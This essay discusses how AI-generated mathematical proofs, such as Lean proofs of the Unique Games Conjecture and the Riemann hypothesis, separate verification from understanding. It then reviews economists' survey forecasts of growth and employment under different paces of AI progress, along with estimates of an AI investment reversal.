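De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* why proof and understanding used to go together. Nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping its main ideas, so a proof that passed inspection usually gave other mathematicians something to understand. AI can now produce proofs that pass inspection without providing that understanding. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier-Stokes problem but not yet a solution. OpenAI did solve it in the ordinary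 sense of the word, so their point is better read as a claim about what mathematicians had hoped to gain from a solution.

Four correct results show how the other three things can come apart.

| Result | Checked | Clear exposition | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurston's theorem on the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces, as first presented | not fully | of the main ideas | Thurston, at least |
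| Unit distance counterexample, May 2026 | by mathematicians | a companion paper | the people who wrote it |
| Unique Games Conjecture, on release in October 2026 | by Lean | poor | hardly anyone |
| Riemann hypothesis, on release in November 2026 | by Lean | none | nobody in full |

A correct result can also have a faulty write-up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a program that uses AI models to referee papers. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived. Checking can also miss an error in the statement itself. Collas recounts a project whose members discovered halfway through that Lean had accepted a theorem they had not meant to prove. Lean gives functions arbitrary values where they are undefined (1/0 equals 0, for example), which had changed the meaning of their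 statement without making any proof invalid.

### Why mathematicians want more than theorems

The best-known case for understanding comes from Bill Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982. In a 1994 essay that Collas quotes, Thurston wrote that "what we are producing is human understanding" and compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. He had seen this difference early in his career, when he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the subject. Thurston thought there was plenty left to discover, but his many results had driven away the people who might have discovered it.

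The profession still rewarded theorems. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives two reasons in his spring 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. The first is that anyone could see that a person had proved a hard theorem, whereas the value of a definition or an explanation was a matter of opinion. The second is that people could rarely prove a hard theorem without inventing a concept that others could use, so the theorem was good evidence of a new idea. Bessis put his own best idea, a definition, in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He made his name with a second paper, which used the definition to settle a known conjecture.

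That evidence loses its value if AI can prove hard theorems without producing concepts that people can use, and the rewards then go to the wrong work. Bessis's example is the start-up Math Inc, which used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning results on sphere packing in 200,000 lines of Lean. Volunteers had been working on the same formalization for years, and they wanted definitions and lemmas that later mathematicians could reuse. Math Inc's code did not supply these, but once the company had taken the credit for being first, nobody had much incentive to add them.

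Bessis feared that within a year a company would spend billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. The actual proof came in November and was almost nine times as long.

Mathematicians whose jobs are at risk have an obvious motive for saying that theorems were never the point of mathematics, but Thurston held this view in 1994, when he had no such motive. His view is about what mathematics is for, though, and a government that pays for mathematics may have other purposes.

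### The Unique Games proof

In a unique game, each of many variables takes one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, and any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. "The second number is three more than the first, counting round a clock" is a constraint of this kind. If every constraint can hold at once, a solution is easy to find: try each value for one variable and work out what the others must be. The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few constraints may fail. For any small ε and δ there is some k for which it is NP-hard to tell games where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games where at most δ can. (NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.)

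*On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) describes a result, reached without AI, that goes halfway to the Unique Games Conjecture, with 1/2 − ε in place of 1 − ε. Specialists were still working towards the full conjecture this September, so they were well prepared to read OpenAI's proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumors of that proof led three of them to rush out their own milestone result.

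One of those readers was Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Lean had certified the theorem, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It drew on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and many of the citations were irrelevant. She then asked GPT-6 Astra what the proof's central device was supposed to guarantee, and the model put together reasonable claims from pieces all over the paper.

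The device encodes each value as a much larger table, which lets the proof convert any instance of a standard hard puzzle into a unique game. A test adds random noise to a position in the table and checks whether the decoded value changes. A table that correctly encodes a value should nearly always pass, which is the *completeness* claim. If a table passes often, one should be able to extract a solution to the original puzzle from it, which is the *soundness* claim. Moshkovitz asked Astra for these two claims.

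Later in October, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, with a separate AI reading for each. According to its page on Unique Games, earlier researchers had proposed more complicated tests but could not fit them together with the rest of the argument. OpenAI's proof is new in that it keeps the simpler kind of test and changes the noise, so that a theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra, who had completed the halfway result, applies without modification. The page also resolves an apparent conflict that the paper does not discuss. A known algorithm solves unique games faster than brute force, but this does not contradict the conjecture because the games that the proof constructs are so large.

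Specialists therefore had a short guide within the month, and AI did much of the reading needed to write it. Nobody could reconstruct the proof from the guide, and Xie did not run the Lean files. Human explanations have similar limits. The 2018 post describes a variant of the halfway proof's construction because its author found the variant easier to understand, but the author warns that it may contain a mistake. An informal explanation is less risky for the new proof, because the proof has a Lean certificate and a mistake in the explanation would not cast doubt on the theorem.

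### Seventeen million lines

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released no paper, only the Lean code and a four-page note. Checking took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives the grounds for certifying the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. None of these steps requires understanding how the proof works.

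*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports Alpöge's own estimate that a version people could read would run to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read ten pages every working day would need a century to read it.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem. It works out at about 70 lines of Lean per page, which suggests a translation of the code rather than a summary of its ideas. Anthropic has also used Claude to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 13 million lines. At 70 lines per page, that would fill about 186,000 pages, but the two papers that completed the human proof in 1995 total about 130 pages, on top of a large earlier literature. Formal proofs are long because they spell out steps that a person would skip, and because people have formalized only a small part of the mathematics behind these proofs. A much shorter account of the Riemann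 proof may therefore exist. But people have to extract its ideas from the code, which they didn't have to do for Fermat because they had already proved the theorem themselves.

AI has also begun to explain such results. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of the proof's 175,187 files, in which a language model has labelled 746 directories by topic. It describes the labels as a guide, not a complete inventory. A separate program that sorts the files by field matches a language model's classification only about half the time. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the proof for themselves.

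### Will people keep the work of explaining?

The forecast that people will explain results that machines have found depends on three claims: machines explain results badly now, they will continue to do so, and someone will still want the explanations.

Experts found plenty of evidence in October that machines explain badly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* collected their first impressions of OpenAI's release. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile, but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read." Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers too vague to count as proofs, so he could not point to a specific flaw in them. Daniel Litt suggested treating the whole release as something like raw data.

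These papers show how models write when a company produces hundreds of papers at once, but they are weak evidence of how well models can explain results when people use them carefully. In First Proof, a test that mathematicians designed, experts have refereed solutions for exposition as well as correctness, and Collas reports that seven of ten problems had solutions of publication-level quality. For *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026), GPT-6 rewrote the entire exposition and added worked examples, while the human author commented on voice and pacing. Exchanges with GPT-6 Astra helped simplify the proof in *Noise Stability on the Hypercube* (2026) by replacing extensive numerical checks with an argument that a reader can follow. Turturean (2026) had an Anthropic model write the first draft of *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* and then edited it.

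Other researchers have written the papers themselves. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) describes Mahdavifar and Beirami's work on a conjecture in information theory. AI produced the proof, and they wrote the paper. In May, outside mathematicians wrote the companion paper explaining OpenAI's unit distance result.

Most of the favorable evidence comes from authors describing their own papers, and First Proof's problems were smaller than the famous conjectures. Models still seem to explain long proofs badly on their own, and much better when an expert keeps asking for changes.

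The claim that AI systems will go on explaining their results badly is a forecast that one ability will stall. It could come true even if AI kept improving at everything else, since progress is uneven. The main argument for it is that no program can score clarity the way Lean checks proofs for correctness, so developers have less to train on. Collas reports that published papers and online forums were disappointing training material, and that AI companies have had to commission new texts from mathematicians. This shows that the skill is hard to teach, but also that companies are paying to teach it.

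Feedback on explanations is also much quicker than feedback on research taste, because readers know within minutes when they are lost. Developers could automate part of the test by giving one model another model's explanation and measuring how much it helps the first model rebuild the proof. But what helps a model might not help a person, and a model trained to satisfy readers might learn to write explanations that only feel clear. Lean would not catch this; the new examples in the pigeonhole paper, for instance, are outside its machine-checked part. Still, if AI continues to improve in general, a lasting stall in its ability to explain results seems unlikely.

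**If progress stalled**, people would have a backlog to work through. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release took one specialist two years to explain properly, the total would be 744 years of work, a little less than a tenth of what the roughly 8,000 research mathematicians in the United States do in one year. That is manageable, although for many of the papers only a few people have the right background. But existing models could still prove more theorems, at perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 each, until they ran out of open problems within their reach. People would have to choose which proofs deserved an explanation. They would probably work as Moshkovitz did, questioning a model about a bad paper until the argument made sense.

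The shared libraries already have a backlog. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that none of the 13 million lines on Fermat's theorem can currently enter Mathlib. Mathlib does not accept AI reviews, its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and about 3,000 submissions were already open.

**If models keep improving**, they would also write the explanations, and could fit each one to what a particular reader already knows. Bessis argues that any mathematics, including the superhuman kind, requires reorganizing proofs into general, reusable ideas, so models might write explanations even without human readers in mind. The work left for people would be learning, which nobody can do for someone else, though a good explanation might shorten it from a year to a month.

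Demand for explanations depends less on the course of AI than on what the result is for. Bessis would think it rational to spend $10 billion on computation to solve the equations of plasma containment if that sped up fusion power, even if nobody understood the solution for a century or two. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis, where understanding is most of what people hope to gain. Even there, demand could fall if proofs arrive faster than anyone can take them in. Young mathematicians may then avoid a field, as they once avoided foliations, leaving nobody who wants to know why its theorems are true.

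### A library of every proof

Litt's essay on First Proof, *Mathematics in the library of Babel*, takes its title from Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible book. The library contains every proof and the clearest possible explanation of each, scattered among vastly more books of nonsense. It would be useless to a mathematician, because finding a proof there would be as hard as writing one.

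Suppose a machine could produce a correct proof of any true mathematical statement it was given. Today's models, together with a proof checker, already do this for some statements. People would no longer need to prove anything themselves, but they would still have to think of statements worth proving. They often would not understand the proofs they received, so explaining them would keep many people busy.

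A more capable AI system would explain machine-found results in the way that suited each reader and answer the reader's questions, which would put most human explainers out of work. If the system could also tell which questions readers would find rewarding, they would need little help from other people in choosing them. Readers would still learn nothing about a result until they read the explanation.

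Collas finds this reassuring. Other people discovered nearly everything that any mathematician understands, and this has never made understanding it less valuable to the mathematician. That is a good reason to keep learning mathematics in such a library, but a much weaker basis for a forecast about jobs, because employers rarely pay people just to understand something. They might pay for understanding that had a further use, such as teaching or judging what AI proposes, but then the forecast depends on whether people would still be needed for that use.

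### Explanation in the experimental sciences

In mathematics, an explanation can wait because a checked proof has already settled whether the theorem is true. Experimental scientists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Collas points out that testing an empirical claim takes data and equipment, and that replication, unlike proof checking, does not scale with the output of machines.

In these sciences, explanations therefore also help predict whether a result will hold in new cases. A theorem holds in every case that its statement covers, even if no one can explain why. A successful drug trial in adults does not establish that the drug is safe for children. Knowing how the drug works is one of the few grounds for predicting whether it will be, and a doctor who lacks that explanation may be wrong about the next patient.

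If AI stalled, people would have to read a backlog of machine-generated hypotheses in biology and test them in laboratories. If AI kept improving, it could clearly explain how a drug works, but it could explain a mechanism that does not exist just as clearly, so somebody would have to run an experiment to check whether the explanation was true. Better explanations would not shorten the time that cells take to grow in these experiments. People would keep doing the experiments for as long as robots were worse at them, which depends on progress in physical tasks rather than in explanation.

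## Growth and employment under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Most work in the economy, like running a laboratory, needs equipment, cooperation and judgments that no program can check, so growth and employment could respond to AI much more slowly than mathematics has. The fullest evidence of what forecasters expect comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, who asked how the US economy would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They did not include a stall, so the survey provides only limited evidence about the effects of one.

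### The respondents and the scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than the full group invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American economists.

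Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about half of freelance jobs that take an expert 8 hours | almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | no human freelancer does better than AI |
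| Research | good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | fast advances in fields such as solar cells, but no revolutions | years of research take months or even days |
| Writing | respectable short stories | novels that need only normal editing | prize-winning novels |
| Office work | well-defined tasks of up to an hour | projects lasting several days | running a company as well as a very good chief executive |
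| Household robots | load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than people | do so in any US home, as fast as most people | also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The other groups gave similar probabilities. For the rapid scenario, superforecasters averaged 13 percent, AI experts (the company and policy groups combined) 16 percent and the public 18 percent. The answers may be similar partly because the researchers showed respondents an earlier panel's averages of 30, 48 and 22 percent for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

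### What economists expect, and whether it adds up

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the date shown. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the wealth share is the share of national wealth that the richest tenth of households own. The last column is the average of the three conditional forecasts, weighted by the mean probability the economists gave each scenario.

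| | Recent level | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Participation, 2050 | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 57.6% |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
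| Wealth share, 2050 | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The law of total probability applies to means, but the economists' median forecasts come close to satisfying it. Weighting their growth forecasts for the late 2040s under slow, moderate and rapid progress by the probability of each scenario gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5, or about 2.6 percent, compared with their overall forecast of 2.5 percent.

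The probability-weighted average of the scenario medians need not equal the overall median, for two reasons. First, a single forecaster's median can differ from her mean, as when Ana's median was 10 percent but her mean only 6.8. Second, the median across forecasters may come from a different person for each question. Suppose three forecasters think slow and fast progress equally likely. They expect growth of 1, 2 and 3 percent respectively if progress is slow, and 2, 6 and 3 percent if it is fast. Their overall forecasts are therefore 1.5, 4 and 3 percent, with a median of 3. But the group's median is 2 percent for slow progress and 3 percent for fast, which average to 2.5, even though each forecaster is consistent.

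This probably explains why the AI experts' figures fit less well. Their median forecasts for growth in the late 2040s are 2.6 percent under slow progress, 4.0 under moderate and 5.3 under rapid. Weighted by the probabilities they gave the scenarios, these average 3.7 percent, but their overall forecast is 3.0. They disagreed far more than the economists did. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 3.1 to 10 percent.

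The researchers' checks did not require an economist's overall forecast to match the weighted average of their three conditional forecasts. They removed an overall forecast only if it fell outside the range of the same person's conditional forecasts. They also asked people to reconsider if the two were too far apart, but someone who forecast 2.5 percent overall would have been asked only if their weighted average was above 15 percent or below minus 10 percent.

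The labor force forecasts are less reliable than the growth forecasts. Without the extra weight for experienced and North American economists, the median participation rate for 2050 in the rapid scenario would be 58 percent instead of 55. This is a large change from reweighting about 60 people, one of whom may count 13 times as much as another. Karger and colleagues' estimate that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress depends on the weighted figure. Because AI may already have displaced some workers in the slow scenario, the estimate also does not measure the full difference between rapid progress and none.

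### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of their best guesses also spanned 1.5 points, from 3.0 to 4.5 percent. A typical economist's own uncertainty was much wider. The median economist gave growth in that scenario a 10 percent chance of falling below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of exceeding 7 percent, so learning which scenario had come true would resolve little of the uncertainty about growth.

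People who agree that AI will surpass nearly all workers can still expect very different labor markets. In the rapid scenario, the ten superforecasters who expected growth of at least 5 percent a year by 2030 gave a median forecast of 30 percent for labor force participation in 2050. Among the 22 who expected slower growth, the median was 59 percent. Economists split the same way, with medians of 47 and 58 percent. By comparison, the superforecasters' medians for the slow and rapid scenarios differed by only 4.5 points.

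Disagreement about outcomes within each scenario accounts for 39.7 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for 0.2 percent. Some of the disagreement within scenarios is still about AI, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and two economists who both assume slow progress until then can expect quite different AI in 2045. But disagreement about AI progress after 2030 cannot explain the forecasts for 2030 itself, where the shares are 11.6 and 0.2 percent, so these economists do seem to disagree more about the economy than about AI.

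A second survey supports this, since its economists thought rapid AI progress was more likely but did not forecast higher growth. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the questions, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice as high as the median economist in the main survey. The LEAP economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 was the same 2.5 percent overall, and their forecast under rapid progress was slightly lower than the main survey's. They may have given rapid progress a higher probability because they had seen newer models, or the difference may simply come from surveying different people.

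### Why economists expect so little change

To explain modest growth, the economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They expected AI to assist 8 percent of working hours by 2030 if progress is slow and 24 percent if it is rapid, up from about 3 percent in 2024. Even with slow progress, they expected the share to reach 25 percent by 2050.

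Evidence from 2026 is consistent with a long lag before AI has large economic effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve staff, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged AI's effects on productivity and jobs to be small so far. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent.

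Studies of young workers are harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13 percent relative fall in US employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall but no link to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Slow diffusion cannot be the whole explanation for the economists' forecasts. If it were the main obstacle, growth in the rapid scenario should be much higher in the late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly two decades to adopt the AI of 2030. The economists' median rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent, while the AI experts' rises from 3.7 to 5.3 percent. The economists may think that the boost will have ended by then, or that an aging population, political conflict and energy shortages will offset it. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which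 Karger and colleagues admit may have drawn forecasts towards those rates.

If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, growth over the next few years depends mostly on AI that already exists. The forecast that AI will assist 8 percent of working hours by 2030 would probably hold even if no better model were built. Without better models, though, AI probably would not reduce labor force participation to 55 percent.

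### Slow progress is not a stall

The slow scenario still assumes real advances on the AI of 2025, when economists answered the first surveys. In that scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the software jobs that take an expert a working day, book a family's holiday as well as a good travel agent and help around the house. Respondents who thought AI might stop improving in 2025 had to count that possibility under "slow", the nearest match. The 39 percent probability that economists gave this scenario therefore includes an unknown probability of a stall.

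As of December 2026, AI has already passed parts of the slow scenario. In that scenario AI can do half of all eight-hour jobs, which corresponds to a 50 percent time horizon of roughly eight hours, and the best models now have horizons of about a work week on METR's tasks. That still falls short of the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all five-day jobs, because a work-week horizon means succeeding at only about half of them. In mathematics, AI is well beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves hard problems in new ways. Everyday office work is harder to place, since none of the six models that Hong tested met an employer's standard. Progress in software and mathematics is also weak evidence of whether robots can do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

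If AI stalled today, an expert panel in 2030 might therefore choose the moderate scenario based on AI's software and research, or the slow one based on its robots. Neither 2.0 nor 2.6 percent growth is therefore the economists' forecast for that case. Respondents seem to have partly anticipated this mixture, since those who departed from the scenarios in their written explanations usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

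To get forecasts for a true stall, researchers could ask: "Suppose that no AI system before 2036 is clearly more capable than the best ones of December 2026, although prices fall and firms keep adopting them. How fast will the US economy grow in each year from 2027 to 2035?" They would have to describe what the 2026 systems can and cannot do, since respondents may have an older model in mind. They would also need to ask for the probability of the stall, and for a 10th and 90th percentile in every scenario. Karger and colleagues asked for those percentiles only for the rapid scenario and overall, and had to infer the spread for the other scenarios.

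The survey question should specify the pace of AI progress for the whole period being forecast. "Slow until 2030" allows progress to speed up in 2031, so the survey's 2050 forecasts are a poor guide to the effects of a permanent stall. Respondents should also give separate forecasts for a stall caused by a technical limit and one caused by a financial crash. Annual forecasts matter because a stall could affect the economy in opposite directions at different times.

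### Adoption continues while investment may fall

In a stall, productivity would still rise as more firms adopted existing AI, but investment depends on how much people expect AI to improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that the technology companies' $1 trillion investment may pay off only if productivity nearly triples. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects spending of $10.3 trillion on the AI buildout from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. Much of that spending would be hard to justify if AI were not going to improve further.

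Investment would fall when investors came to believe that AI progress had stalled, which could happen well before or after a stall began, or without one. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), worries that people will pull out of AI because it has not raised productivity immediately, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026). In that case, slow adoption would cause investment to crash while models were still improving.

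### What the boom adds to GDP

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates how much the US economy now depends on the AI boom. He uses FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main economic model, to compare the actual economy with one in which data center spending had kept to its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He estimates that this extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because he assumes that three quarters of it goes to imports, which add nothing to US output.

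The stock market boom that came with the buildout roughly doubles the effect, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. With the boom included, GDP is about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. Higher interest rates offset part of the boost by discouraging other investment, such as housing. The estimate excludes any productivity gains from using AI, so it measures the part of AI's effect that a stall puts most directly at risk.

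An earlier calculation by Furman made the economy look far more dependent on AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been almost zero without data centers and information-processing technology. That calculation removed a category of spending from the accounts without accounting for how much of the equipment was imported or what else Americans would have produced. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 than to demand. The 2026 estimate is a much better guide to what would happen if the boom ended, though it comes from a single model.

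A stall in AI progress would not necessarily make spending collapse. In Furman's model, if data center spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, GDP at the end of 2028 is about 0.45 percent higher than without the buildout. If spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, GDP is 0.7 percent higher. Growth would suffer little if companies stopped training larger models but kept building data centers to serve new customers. An outright fall in spending would be more dangerous, especially if share prices fell with it.

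### Estimates of a reversal

If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, Furman's model implies that US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would not be a recession. The consultancy Capital Economics also expects that an AI pullback would slow growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Demand could stay firm even if AI progress stalled, since customers would still want the AI they already had.

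Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each dollar they gain in shares. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share prices would cut consumption by about $81 billion, or roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP. According to Econbrowser, this alone probably would not make the economy shrink, but disorder in financial markets could depress spending further.

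Institutions that include such disorder in their scenarios project worse outcomes. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026) reports scenarios from the OECD and Bloomberg's researchers, and *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds the OECD's figure for 2028. The IMF's scenario comes from the same report as Georgieva's warning.

| Source of estimate | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
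| Furman | Data center boom ends and AI stock gains disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| OECD | Energy stays expensive, share prices fall and investors demand more for taking risks | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027, 0.6 in 2028 |
| IMF | AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose confidence | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg | US shares fall 20 percent, credit tightens and data center investment pauses | World GDP 1.3 percent lower in the first year, US growth close to zero |

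None of these is a forecast that the boom will end, and none models a stall itself. The OECD's figures also include the effects of expensive energy, which is unrelated to AI progress. Furman's and Bloomberg's results differ at least partly because of Bloomberg's assumptions about credit and uncertainty. A stall that investors recognized gradually might look more like Furman's case, and one that surprised heavily indebted companies might look more like Bloomberg's. Other countries would suffer in either case because they make most of the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier.

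Large Wall Street banks expect US economic growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, mainly because growth in AI investment is passing its peak, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026). Slower economic growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that AI progress had stalled.

### The two effects together

Whether adoption could make up for lost investment depends on how much existing AI can add to productivity, and estimates differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will add 1.5 percent to US GDP by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year if the gain is spread evenly over a decade. If existing systems alone could deliver that much, growth under Furman's reversal would be about 0.35 points lower in the first year than it would be without either effect, about 0.1 points lower in the second, and about 0.15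 points higher after that.

The OECD has estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. At the low end, adoption would cancel most of the loss in the first year, and at the high end the economy would grow faster despite the crash. The smaller estimates seem more realistic for the first few years, because AI had shown so little effect on productivity by early 2026. A financial crisis on the scale of Bloomberg's scenario would easily outweigh gains that small.

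Such a reversal would barely show up in Karger and colleagues' survey. A loss of 0.75% of GDP over two years lowers average growth over five years by 0.15 percentage points a year, much less than the difference between the slow and moderate scenarios. A respondent who expected a crash in 2027 could therefore still give an ordinary forecast for 2030.

A stall could also reduce employment at first but leave more people in work later. On Furman's figures, reversing the boom would raise US unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people, who might include data center builders. Over a longer period, slower progress might allow other workers, such as bookkeepers, to keep their jobs. The economists expected labor force participation in 2030 to be 2.2 percentage points higher with slow progress than with rapid progress, a difference of about 6 million people.
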